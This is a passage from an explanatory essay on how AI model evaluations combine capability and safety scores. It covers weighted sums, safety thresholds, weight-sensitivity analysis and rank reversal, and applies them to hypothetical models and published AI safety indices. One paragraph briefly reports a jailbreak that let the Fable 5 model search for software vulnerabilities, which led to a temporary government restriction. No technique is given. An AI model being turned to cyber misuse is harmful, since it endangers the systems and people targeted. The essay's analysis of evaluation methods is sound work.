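GPT-6.2 Astra is best in every column, so readers can rank it above the other two models on these three measures without choosing weights. Keeping the original units also lets readers work out what a number means for them. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts at chemical misuse would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against Astra and 69% against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a few percentage points can matter. It would be much harder to do with a normalised score.

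Profiles are harder to compare when the tests differ. Gray Swan has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, so at least half of Astra's results have no counterpart in Neon's. Anyone publishing a total score would have to estimate the missing results or ignore the extra ones. A profile can show the gaps, but a buyer still has to decide how to interpret them.

### Thresholds that usefulness cannot offset

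For the gravest risks, supporters of separate reporting want rules about what companies must do, as well as a separate column for safety results. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, which set out how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of these policies and conditions for halting development in eight. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability. If a model has that ability, the company must put stronger safeguards in place.

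OpenAI's policy has two levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Neither rule makes an exception for a model that is unusually good at something else, but OpenAI can still release the model once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

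The same kind of rule would work in the example of P, Q and R. Suppose the regulator requires any model that scores 85 or more for capability to score at least 60 for safeguards. P scores 90 for capability but only 40 for safeguards, so it fails, and it would still fail if its capability rose to 100. Q and R score below 85 for capability, so the rule does not apply to them. If the software firm applies its usual weights to Q and R, R wins by 73.3 to 72. A threshold followed by a weighted sum can therefore select a model that could not come first under any weights while P was available. Unlike ELECTRE's veto, the threshold would also exclude P if it were the only model on the market.

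The drawback of a threshold is that a small difference in score can change the result. If P scored 84 for capability, it would pass with the same poor safeguards, although a difference of a few points may be only measurement error. An assessor should therefore publish the scores along with the pass or fail. A threshold also doesn't show which of the passing models is best.

Governments can impose similar limits. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The order reportedly followed a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Fable 5 became unavailable even though it had the highest score on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance projects, with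 about double the success rate of the next-best model. Access returned on July 1, after Anthropic had worked with the government on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts.

### When companies move the thresholds

A safety threshold stops high capability from offsetting poor safety only while it is enforced. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, so they may have judged the changes more severely than others would.

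Anthropic disputes the broader charge that it has become careless. In September, after a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives", the company pointed to its responsible scaling policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* says the policy sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. If the company can choose between the two, the policy is a weaker commitment than a promise to stop.

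If a company relaxes a threshold because a valuable model is about to cross it, the model's value has still outweighed the danger. This compensation is harder to detect than in a weighted sum because the company doesn't have to state an exchange rate. Outsiders might not even be able to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that discretionary wording limited what regulators could verify, and seven of the twelve companies it assessed scored 0% for involving internal auditors. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urges Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable and says it is unclear who inside the company could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement.

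The law helps to some extent. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets them define their own thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, so a company whose model reached the top tier would have to add a higher one.

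Even a firm threshold covers only the dangers its writers considered. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that Anthropic's policy has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Those errors may never trigger a catastrophic-risk threshold, however common they are, so buyers need to see them in the profile.

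### Private weighting

Critics of separate reporting point out that somebody still has to choose. A buyer who gets separate safety and capability scores instead of a total will weigh them privately, perhaps without noticing, and may weigh them differently next time.

Suppose one department of the public agency picks P over Q. It gives up 40 safeguards points and 10 honesty points to gain 20 capability points, so it must value a capability point at more than two safeguards points. Another department, choosing between two equally honest models, gives up 20 capability points to gain 25 safeguards points, so it must value a capability point at less than 1.25 safeguards points. If every point on a scale has the same value, no single set of weights fits both decisions. The departments may have good reasons to differ, for example if only one of them deals with the public. But if neither wrote down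 its exchange rate, the agency's head would probably never learn that they disagreed.

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good as Anthropic's Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI released a version to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses, while Anthropic kept Mythos restricted. The companies may have had different confidence in their safeguards or valued public access differently, but the test results can't show which. When the US government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak, Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did. It later called for a shared framework for judging how severe a jailbreak is. If Anthropic was right, the government was treating similar models differently.

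Supporters of separate reporting reply that decision makers, not the company that publishes an index, should choose how to weigh safety against capability. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, and a firm's owners can dismiss its managers, but neither can hold a testing company to account for the weights it chooses. Buyers who start from an overall score such as the Intelligence Index also still have to weigh it against cost, speed and everything else it leaves out.

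The reply is convincing about who should decide, but it does not make those decisions consistent. A public body could fix that by publishing its weights and reasons along with the profile, ideally before it knows which model the weights favour. It would then be using a weighted sum, and would disagree with supporters of that method only about whether the tester or the user should set the weights.

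Separate reporting also does not by itself adapt an assessment to different stakeholders, because the firm, the agency and the regulator all receive the same table. That may be enough for a regulator with staff to study it, but a programmer in a hurry may look only at the capability column. Thresholds matter most for that reader, because a model that fails a binding threshold will not be on the list.

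## How much rankings depend on the weights

P ranks first under the software firm's weights, which set capability at 0.7, while Q ranks first under the public agency's, which set it at 0.4. A public body that publishes its weights therefore also shows readers how to change its ranking. Critics of multi-criteria scoring say such rankings are arbitrary, because a tester can look for weights that make a preferred model win. Supporters reply that the weights represent a stakeholder's priorities and so should affect the result.

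The supporters are right about disagreements between stakeholders. The firm and the safety regulator want different things from a model, and a method that ignored this would be of little use to either. The critics have a point about uncertainty within one stakeholder. If the firm's managers would be equally happy with two sets of weights, one of which puts P first and the other Q, their priorities don't settle the choice, and a ranking that names only P as the winner is misleading. An analyst can test for this by checking how far the weights can move before the ranking changes.

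### Changing one weight at a time

In one-at-a-time analysis, the analyst changes one weight, adjusts the others in proportion so that they still add up to 1, and recalculates the totals. All three stakeholders count safeguards twice as much as honesty. If capability has a weight of c, safeguards therefore gets two thirds of what is left and honesty gets one third. P's lead over Q is

20c − 40 × ⅔(1 − c) − 10 × ⅓(1 − c) = 50c − 30

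P and Q tie when c is exactly 0.6, with totals of about 72.7 each. The same calculation for R gives the full ranking at every weight.

| Capability's weight | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 0.548 | Q, R, P |
| 0.548 to 0.6 | Q, P, R |
| 0.6 to 0.649 | P, Q, R |
| Above 0.649 | P, R, Q |

A stability interval is the range over which one weight can move without changing a given result, here which model comes first.

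| Stakeholder | First | Capability | Safeguards | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | P | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.29 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Public agency | Q | 0 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 1 | any weight |
| Safety regulator | Q | 0 to 0.6 | any weight | any weight |

Stakeholders can use these intervals to decide which weights need the most thought. The firm gives safeguards a weight of 0.2, not far below the limit of 0.29, so its managers should choose that weight carefully. The agency's officials don't need to debate the weight on honesty, because no value would change their choice.

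The method's weakness is that people may be unsure about several weights at once. Weights of 0.61 for capability, 0.28 for safeguards and 0.11 for honesty each lie inside the firm's interval for that criterion, but with these weights Q wins by 72.8 to 72.7.

### Trying every set of weights

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Risto Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, varies all the weights together. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) explains that, for a weighted sum, the analyst assumes a probability distribution over the possible weights. An analyst who knows nothing about the stakeholder's priorities can treat every set of weights as equally likely. The analyst then calculates the share of weights that puts each model first, second and so on. Analysts usually estimate these shares, called rank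 acceptability indices, by drawing thousands of random sets of weights.

With three criteria, the shares can be worked out by hand. P beats Q when 20 times capability's weight is more than 40 times safeguards' weight plus 10 times honesty's. Because the weights add up to 1, this means P comes first when capability's weight minus safeguards' weight is more than 1/3. All the possible weights form a triangle with one criterion at each corner, and those that put P first form a smaller triangle at the capability corner. The smaller triangle has ⅔ × ⅓ = 2/9 of the area, so P comes first for about 22% of all possible weights.

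| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 22% | 6% | 72% |
| Q | 78% | 5% | 17% |
| R | 0% | 90% | 10% |

R never ranks first, but it rarely ranks last. That might be useful to a committee whose members could not agree on weights.

SMAA also helps people who cannot state their weights. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) describes the central weight vector, which represents the preferences of a typical decision-maker who would put a given model first. In a weighted sum, it is the average of all the weights under which that model wins. P's central weights are 0.667 for capability, 0.111 for safeguards and 0.222 for honesty. Q's are 0.238, 0.397 and 0.365. A buyer can judge which set is closer to their own view.

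However, Q's 78% depends on which weights the analyst decided to include, so it is not the probability that Q is the better model. If a buyer specifies only that capability has the largest weight, P comes first under 61% of the remaining sets of weights. If the analyst keeps the weights for safeguards and honesty at a ratio of two to one and treats every weight for capability as equally likely, P comes first under 40% of the resulting sets. The firm has stated its priorities, so it has no reason to care that Q comes first under most other sets of weights.

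The scores are uncertain too, and SMAA can allow for this. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) describes a version with one probability distribution for the weights and another for the scores. Suppose a buyer gives capability a weight of 0.62 and keeps the usual two-to-one ratio between the other criteria. P then leads Q by one point. If every score has an independent standard error of two points, the chance that P is really ahead is only about 70%, even though 0.62 is inside P's stability interval. An assessor should treat models this close to the boundary as roughly tied.

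### Testing the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a composite index that policymakers and journalists might well quote as a ranking. The summer edition grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. Experts could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight.

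| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | D− (0.88) |
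| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | F (0.33) |

The index grades companies' practices, not individual models, and has no criterion for capability, so it can't show a trade-off between safety and capability. It does, however, combine different aspects of safety into one grade. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. One reviewer called the company's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". A B+ for information sharing helps offset the D+ in the average. Readers can at least see this, because the institute prints the domain grades below the overall one.

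Even equal weighting involves a choice, because the equal weights can be applied to domains or to indicators. Weighting domains equally makes each worth about 17% of the total. Because existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, weighting indicators equally would cut existential safety to 11% and raise information sharing to 27%.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI hardly depends on the weights, because its letter grades are at least as good in every domain. The one exception hidden by the letters is risk assessment, where both companies got a C+ but the institute reports that OpenAI leads. On the institute's scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B− 2.7. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 earned a C+, so each letter seems to cover all the scores from its own value up to the next letter's. If so, OpenAI's lead on risk assessment is less than 0.4. Even with a lead that large,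 and with the other five domains weighted equally, OpenAI would rank above Anthropic only if risk assessment counted for more than about 57% of the total. A reader who cared almost only about risk assessment and existential safety might also rank OpenAI higher, since the two companies' grades match in each of those domains.

Changing the weights can change a company's grade even when its rank stays the same. Using the numeric values of the letter grades, Anthropic averages 2.55 when all domains are weighted equally. If existential safety counted for half the total and the other domains shared the rest equally, its average would fall to 2.05. Anthropic would still be ahead of OpenAI, but its grade would drop from a C+ to a C.

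Lower in the ranking, Z.ai places above Alibaba Cloud, 0.88 to 0.87, even though Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are at least as good in every domain and better on governance. The letters round off the underlying scores, so Z.ai must be slightly ahead within some of the grades they share. A small change in the weights could reverse this order. If Alibaba Cloud led by 0.35 on governance, for example, raising that domain's weight from 17% to about 19% would be enough.

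Alibaba Cloud and xAI can change places as well. Their letters are the same for existential safety and information sharing. On the letters' values, xAI gains 0.7 on risk assessment and 0.3 on safety frameworks, while Alibaba Cloud gains 1.7 on current harms and 0.7 on governance. So xAI moves ahead when

0.7 × risk assessment + 0.3 × safety frameworks > 1.7 × current harms + 0.7 × governance

where each name stands for the weight of that domain. If the other five domains have equal weights, risk assessment must count for more than 37.5%. This is only approximate, because each letter covers a range of scores. Allowing for that range and using the published totals, the real threshold could be as low as 32% or much higher than 37.5%. A reader who mainly wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities might choose such a weight. They would then be ranking xAI higher despite its F for current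 harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

Nobody outside the panel can run the same test on the 37 indicators, because the reviewers did not have to use fixed weights and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

### Two scorecards that disagree

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, published much more of their arithmetic in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards alone don't explain the low scores.

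The criteria fall into four dimensions, each weighted 25%. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted items by how important they thought each one was. A criterion's share of the total is the product of the weights at each level. Covering the main risks in the research literature is worth 50% × 40% × 25% = 5%. A policy of halting development when a company cannot achieve the required safeguards is worth 20% × 65% × 25% = 3.25%. Someone who thinks the purpose of a safety framework is to make halting possible should reject these weights, because they count the halting policy for less than risk coverage.

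The paper's description of its methods and overall results includes no test of how the ranking changes with the weights, but it provides the scores needed to run one. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The table below shows how much each dimension's weight could change before OpenAI overtook Anthropic, if the other three dimensions split the remaining weight equally.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic leads if the weight is |
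|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | below 36% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | below 34% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | any weight |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | above 19% |

The limits are approximate because the scores are rounded to whole percentages. If every set of weights for the four dimensions is equally likely, Anthropic comes first under about 57% of them and OpenAI under the other 43%. None of the other ten companies can come first, because either Anthropic or OpenAI dominates each of them. The scores support the conclusion that these two companies lead the field, but not that one has a clearly better framework than the other.

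Small differences in scoring matter as much as the weights here. The researchers accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). On a criterion worth 5% of the total, that difference is 1.25 points, which is more than Anthropic's lead.

Other disagreements have little to do with weights. SaferAI's researchers gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a higher grade than Meta in all six domains, so no weights could put Meta ahead in their index. SaferAI's researchers attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit commitments in the frameworks, where Meta gave more detail about how harm might occur and how it would monitor models after release. Other assessments also considered safety research and information about particular models.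 Some frameworks had also changed by the time the institute's reviewers graded them. Testing the weights of either scorecard would not have revealed any of this, because a sensitivity test changes only the weights, not the criteria or scores.

### When a criterion's influence differs from its weight

A published weight may also mislead readers about how much a criterion affects the ranking, as HarmBench's did in the HELM Safety average. In the AI Safety Index, governance grades range from B to F, while existential safety grades range only from D+ to F. With equal weights, governance can therefore separate two companies' overall scores by up to about 0.5 points, and existential safety by only about 0.2.

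Correlations between criteria have a similar effect. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. The dean has standardised the scores, so each criterion varies by the same amount. Teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7, while publication scores are uncorrelated with either. The squared correlation with the total score is then 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could reasonably complain that teaching seems to count for nearly three times as much as publications.

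Paruolo and colleagues measured this kind of influence in real indices by estimating how much the variation in total scores would shrink, on average, if one criterion were held fixed. They called this the criterion's main effect. In the 2009 Human Development Index, which ranked countries, the weights differed by a factor of three but the main effects were almost the same.

| Indicator | Weight | Main effect |
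|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 81% |
| GDP per capita | 33% | 84% |

The main effects add up to far more than 100% because countries that do well on one indicator tend to do well on the others. Each indicator therefore ranks countries in roughly the same way, and the researchers call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, two groups of indicators each had a weight of 2/7, but holding one fixed would have removed about two thirds of the variation in the totals, while holding the other fixed would have removed less than a tenth. This happened because countries that were strong in some groups tended to be weak in others.

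This matters for AI models if safer models tend to be less capable, as in the example of P, Q and R. The agency gives capability and safeguards the same weight of 0.4, but it ranks the models Q, R, P, which is the reverse of their order by capability. An official who read that capability made up 40% of the score would probably not expect this ranking.

The weight of 0.4 is still correct, because it trades one criterion against another at the rate the agency intended. Safeguards has more influence only because the models differ more on it. Measures of influence can also mislead. The squared correlation between capability and the agency's totals is 0.95, which suggests that capability has a very large influence, but the more capable models have lower totals.

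*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) proposes adjusting the formula so that each criterion's influence matches its stated weight. The adjusted formula multiplies the standardised scores by R⁻¹W, where W is the list of intended weights and R is the table of correlations between the criteria. In a simulation with five indicators, two had twice the weight of the others, so each of those two should have shared four times as much variance with the total. The adjusted formula produced this ratio every time, while an ordinary weighted sum did so only when the correlations between the indicators were nearly equal.

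However, the adjustment changes the exchange rates between criteria. The dean would have to count a point for publications 1.7 times as much as a point for teaching. When the intended weights are unequal, the adjustment can even make one of them negative. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.7 and intended weights of 2 and 1, the formula multiplies the first by 1.3 and the second by −0.4, leaving aside a common scaling factor. A model would then lose points for improving on the second criterion. When Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give each criterion its declared influence, some of the weights had to be negative in four of the five indices they tried.

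Beauducel and Kock suggest using their formula for investment funds, where a manager may want each asset to contribute a set share of the risk. Someone choosing an AI model usually wants to control the trade-offs between criteria, and the ordinary weights suit that purpose better. The assessor can keep those weights and report each criterion's influence separately.

### Publishing the range of weights

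An assessor could settle most of the dispute over a particular scorecard by publishing the range of weights over which its ranking holds. For P, Q and R, the assessor need only state that P comes first if capability's weight minus safeguards' weight is more than 1/3, and that otherwise Q does. The firm's difference is 0.5, so it can see that P comes first under its weights, while the agency and the regulator can see that Q comes first under theirs. A manager who picked weights to favour P would also have to defend a difference of more than 1/3 in public.

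Testing a few sets of weights is less informative than stating which weights make an option win. Aksoy and colleagues tried 12 sets, but they could have stated that GPT-4o won under any weights. When a scorecard has too many criteria for a simple rule, the assessor can report each option's possible ranks instead. *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (2019) describes using SMAA to find each option's best, worst and most frequent rank. For the twelve safety frameworks, such a report would show that Anthropic, the winner under equal weights, could place only first or second if just one other company could overtake it.

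Meta could pass Anthropic if risk analysis and evaluation had nearly all the weight, so Anthropic could rank anywhere from first to third. OpenAI could too, because G42, an Emirati technology company, would pass it if governance had nearly all the weight.

The Future of Life Institute could allow the same check on its index by publishing domain scores to two decimal places, as it already does for overall scores. Readers could then calculate how much weight on governance would put Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai, and how much weight on risk assessment would put xAI above Alibaba Cloud. They might still disagree about whether those weights are reasonable, but they would know which rankings depend on that choice.

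## When adding a model reorders the others

Under some scoring methods, adding a third model can make two others swap places, even if the weights and both models' test results stay the same. This rank reversal matters more for AI models than for most things people rank, because new models come out so often. If an agency recommends Q one month and P the next, the addition of a model it would never buy isn't a good enough reason for the change.

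### One hopeless model changes the winner

Suppose the public agency rescales the scores on each criterion so that the worst model in the table gets 0 and the best gets 1, then applies its weights of 0.4 for capability, 0.4 for safeguards and 0.2 for honesty. Q comes first. Then someone adds model T, which scores lower than the other three models on every criterion, with 60 for capability, 0 for safeguards and 20 for honesty.

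| Model | Rescaled total without T | Rescaled total with T | Total on the fixed 0-to-100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.76 | 64 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.73 | 74 |
| R | 0.44 | 0.72 | 67.6 |
| T | | 0 | 28 |

P goes from last to first. On the fixed scale, T simply joins at the bottom and the other totals stay where they were.

T has this effect because it changes how much a point on each criterion is worth relative to the others. It widens the range of capability scores from 20 points to 30, safeguards from 40 to 80, and honesty from 10 to 50. The agency keeps the weight of each criterion the same, so each point counts for less, but capability points lose the least. Before T was added, a capability point was worth two safeguards points or one honesty point. Now it is worth 2.7 safeguards points or 3.3 honesty points, which favors P.

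The agency could restore its original ranking by repeating the swing weighting with the new ranges. If its preferences had not changed, it would give capability a weight of 0.22, safeguards 0.59 and honesty 0.19, and the ranking would again be Q, R, P. But it would have to repeat the weighting whenever a new model moved the end of a range. Fixing the ends of each scale once is much less work, and it prevents P's developer from winning the agency's contract by entering an obsolete product alongside P.

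### A copy that beats the original

The long argument about rank reversal began with the analytic hierarchy process. In 1983, the operations researchers Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example with three options, A, B and C, and three equally weighted criteria. They then added a fourth option, D, an exact copy of B. Each cell below shows an option's share of the criterion before and after they added D.

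| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/11, then 1/20 | 9/11, then 9/12 | 8/18, then 8/27 | 0.45, then 0.37 |
| B | 9/11, then 9/20 | 1/11, then 1/12 | 9/18, then 9/27 | 0.47, then 0.29 |
| C | 1/11, then 1/20 | 1/11, then 1/12 | 1/18, then 1/27 | 0.08, then 0.06 |
| D | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.29 |

B ranked ahead of A until D, a copy of B, was added. Classic AHP makes the options' values on each criterion add up to 1, so adding D greatly reduced B's share on criterion 1, where B was strong. It barely reduced A's share on criterion 2, where A was strong and D was weak. The judgements behind these numbers are perfectly consistent, so the consistency ratio does not reveal the problem. Mazurek and Calvo found a different kind of reversal, which came from rescoring the same judgements without adding an option.

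Belton and Gear suggested dividing each value by the best value on that criterion instead of by the sum. B then leads A by 0.70 to 0.67, and adding a copy doesn't change either score.

Thomas Saaty and Luis Vargas replied in 1984 that the new procedure could produce reversals too. Suppose option E is twice as good as B on criterion 1 and only as good as C on the other two. E becomes the yardstick for criterion 1, which halves B's value there from 1 to 0.5. A now leads B by 0.65 to 0.54, although E scores only 0.41. Belton and Gear answered that the weights should have changed along with the yardstick. The agency would make the same correction by repeating its swing weighting.

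Saaty and Vargas also argued that some reversals are legitimate, because an option's value can depend on what else is available. A quality may be less valuable when several options share it than when only one has it. This is true of some choices. For example, a public agency that wanted to avoid depending on one supplier might value a model less if every other department already used a near copy of it.

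But the agency would then care about diversity of supply, which it could add as a criterion. Classic AHP applies the discount for copies to everyone, including a hospital that only wants to know which model is safer. A stakeholder may also learn something from a new model. An official who had never seen a safeguards score of 0 might decide after seeing T's that safeguards deserve more weight. The official can record and defend that change of priorities. T's effect on the rescaled totals involved no such change, and it helped the model with the weakest safeguards of the original three.

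Dyer thought the argument about legitimacy missed the underlying problem. In his 1990 critique, he attributed rank reversal to people weighting the criteria without considering the range of scores that the weights would multiply. He proposed normalising the weights and scores over the same range, as value theory does.

Saaty later offered two modes. The "distributive" mode keeps the shares that add up to 1, for decisions where copies should matter. The "ideal" mode divides each score by the best score on that criterion, much as Belton and Gear had proposed. The ideal mode protects a ranking from copies and from hopeless models like T, since neither sets a new best score. It does not protect against a model like E, which does, and AI developers set new best scores on individual tests every few weeks. An analyst can avoid this reordering by dividing by a fixed reference score instead of the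 current record.

A multiplicative version of AHP avoids the problem without fixed references. It raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so the comparison between two models a and b is

V(a)/V(b) = Π (sᵢ(a)/sᵢ(b))^wᵢ

where sᵢ is the score on criterion i and Π means multiplying over all the criteria. If the analyst divides every score on a criterion by the same number, that number cancels out, and no third model appears in the formula. With the agency's weights, P gets 60, R about 67 and Q about 74, whoever else is in the table. However, like classic AHP, it is unreliable for scores with no natural zero, such as Elo ratings. A score of 0 on any criterion also reduces the total to 0, as it would for T.

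### Reversals in ELECTRE

Outranking methods compare models in pairs, so adding a model doesn't change the comparisons between the others when the thresholds are fixed. It can still change how the others fare in the rankings and shortlists that analysts build from those comparisons.

For example, the software firm's shortlist is P and Q, but if P's developer withdraws it, the shortlist becomes R alone. R replaces Q even though the firm's comparison between them has not changed.

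Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008), in *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, put ELECTRE II and III, two versions that produce rankings, through three tests:

1. Replace one of the options that did not win with a worse one. The winner should stay the same.
2. Split the problem into pairs and rank each pair separately. The results should not form a circle.
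3. If there is no circle, put the pairs back together. The resulting order should match the original ranking.

Of ten cases from the published literature, including choices of waste-management systems and power plants, six failed the first test and nine failed the second. The only case left for the third test failed that too. The study also used 10,000 random problems for each of hundreds of combinations of options and criteria. The winner generally changed more often as the number of options grew. With seven or nine options and certain numbers of criteria, the pairwise results almost always contained a circle.

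One case was the choice among five sites for a wastewater plant in Ireland, using seven criteria. Site 2 came first and site 5 second. Wang and Triantaphyllou then took one point off every score of site 3, which had come third. Sites 2 and 5 now tied for first, although neither site's scores had changed.

ELECTRE II distinguishes strong outranking from weak, which helps explain such results. Suppose two models are equally good, but one strongly outranks a third model while the other outranks it only weakly. The first model ranks higher. If the third model gets worse, both may outrank it strongly, and the top two then tie. Each step is reasonable, but the order of the top two depends on how strongly each outranks a worse model. Both methods also use a reference value calculated from all the models present. In ELECTRE II, this is the largest difference between any two models on any criterion,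 so adding a very bad model can make every other difference smaller by comparison.

Failing the second test is less damaging than it sounds, since Figueira and colleagues consider circular preferences a weakness only for people who already assume that preferences must not be circular. The first test is harder to dismiss, since few stakeholders would want their choice of winner to depend on how bad one of the losers is.

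Figueira and Roy (2009), in *A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives by using some ELECTRE methods"*, accepted that the tests had identified limitations but interpreted them differently. As Figueira and colleagues restate their view, an analysis does not uncover a pre-existing true ranking, and if two options change places when a third is added, the comparison between them was never robust, which the decision-maker is better off knowing. They add that a stable result can still be meaningless, for example if it comes from adding numbers that should not be added.

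Wang and Triantaphyllou's tests give some support to this, because reversals tended to occur when options were close together. But readers learn that a comparison is fragile only if somebody reruns the analysis with a different set of options, so an agency that publishes a single ELECTRE ranking gives them no warning. Figueira and colleagues also point out that many decisions involve a small, fixed list of options, so the problem never arises. That is true of sites for a wastewater plant, but hardly of AI models. Because the list of models keeps growing, ELECTRE TRI, which uses fixed profiles, is the safer ELECTRE method for judging them.

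### When PROMETHEE II can reverse

Each added model changes the net flows that PROMETHEE II uses to rank models. With a preference function that reaches 1 at a lead of 20 points, the agency's net flows are 0.19 for Q, −0.05 for R and −0.14 for P.

Model U scores 89 for capability, 20 for safeguards and 40 for honesty. It is roughly P with most of its protections removed, and P beats it on every criterion. Adding U changes the net flows to 0.20 for Q, 0.11 for P and 0.10 for R, so P overtakes R. P and R both get full credit for beating U on safeguards and honesty, but P narrowly beats U on capability while R loses to it by 10 points. P's developer could cause this reversal by listing a less guarded version of its own model.

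Mareschal, De Smet and Nemery De Bellevaux (2008) worked out when such reversals are possible. Adding or removing one model cannot change the order of two others if their net flows differ by more than

2/(n − 1)

where n is the number of models, including the third one. A net flow is an average over n − 1 opponents, and each opponent contributes between −1 and 1. The most a single opponent can do is add 1 to one model's sum and subtract 1 from the other's, which changes the gap between their averages by 2/(n − 1).

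With four models the limit is 0.67, so almost any pair could reverse. With 74 models, the number given on Artificial Analysis's page for Claude Fable 5.2, it would be 0.027. This limit applies to one change at a time, and ten new models could together have ten times as much effect. A model that dominates another never falls below it, whichever other models are in the table.

Dejaegere and De Smet (2022), in *A new threshold for the detection of possible rank reversal occurrences*, later proposed a stricter limit, and Coquelet, Dejaegere and De Smet (2023) looked for a way to identify which third options could reverse a particular pair. Coquelet, Dejaegere and De Smet (2025), in *Evaluating the Promethee ii Ranking Quality*, then applied PROMETHEE II to the data behind five well-known indices. The share of countries or universities that might change places with another ranged from 23% for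 the Human Development Index to 65% for the World Happiness Report. These shares may be too high, because the test also flags some reversals that cannot happen.

Yves De Smet has warned that letting a third option affect how two others rank may invite manipulation. He proposes ranking many samples of the options to estimate how likely one is to rank above another. If P beat R in only half of the samples, P's position relative to R in the full table would deserve little weight.

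### Arrow's theorem, with criteria as voters

Much of the trouble comes from methods that use a model's position among its rivals. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method that relies only on positions must give up something. His theorem concerned voters choosing between alternatives, but it applies equally well if each criterion is a "voter" that ranks the models. Suppose there are at least two criteria and three models. No rule for combining the criteria's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

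- It works for every possible combination of rankings, and always produces a complete ranking with no circles.
- If every criterion ranks P above Q, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of P and Q depends only on how each criterion orders P and Q, and not on where any other model stands.
- No single criterion decides the order of every pair regardless of the rest.

The third condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow kept the list of models fixed and considered what happens when the criteria rank the other models differently. Rank reversal is a closely related problem in which the list itself changes. Arrow's theorem also causes difficulties when an agency combines several people's rankings.

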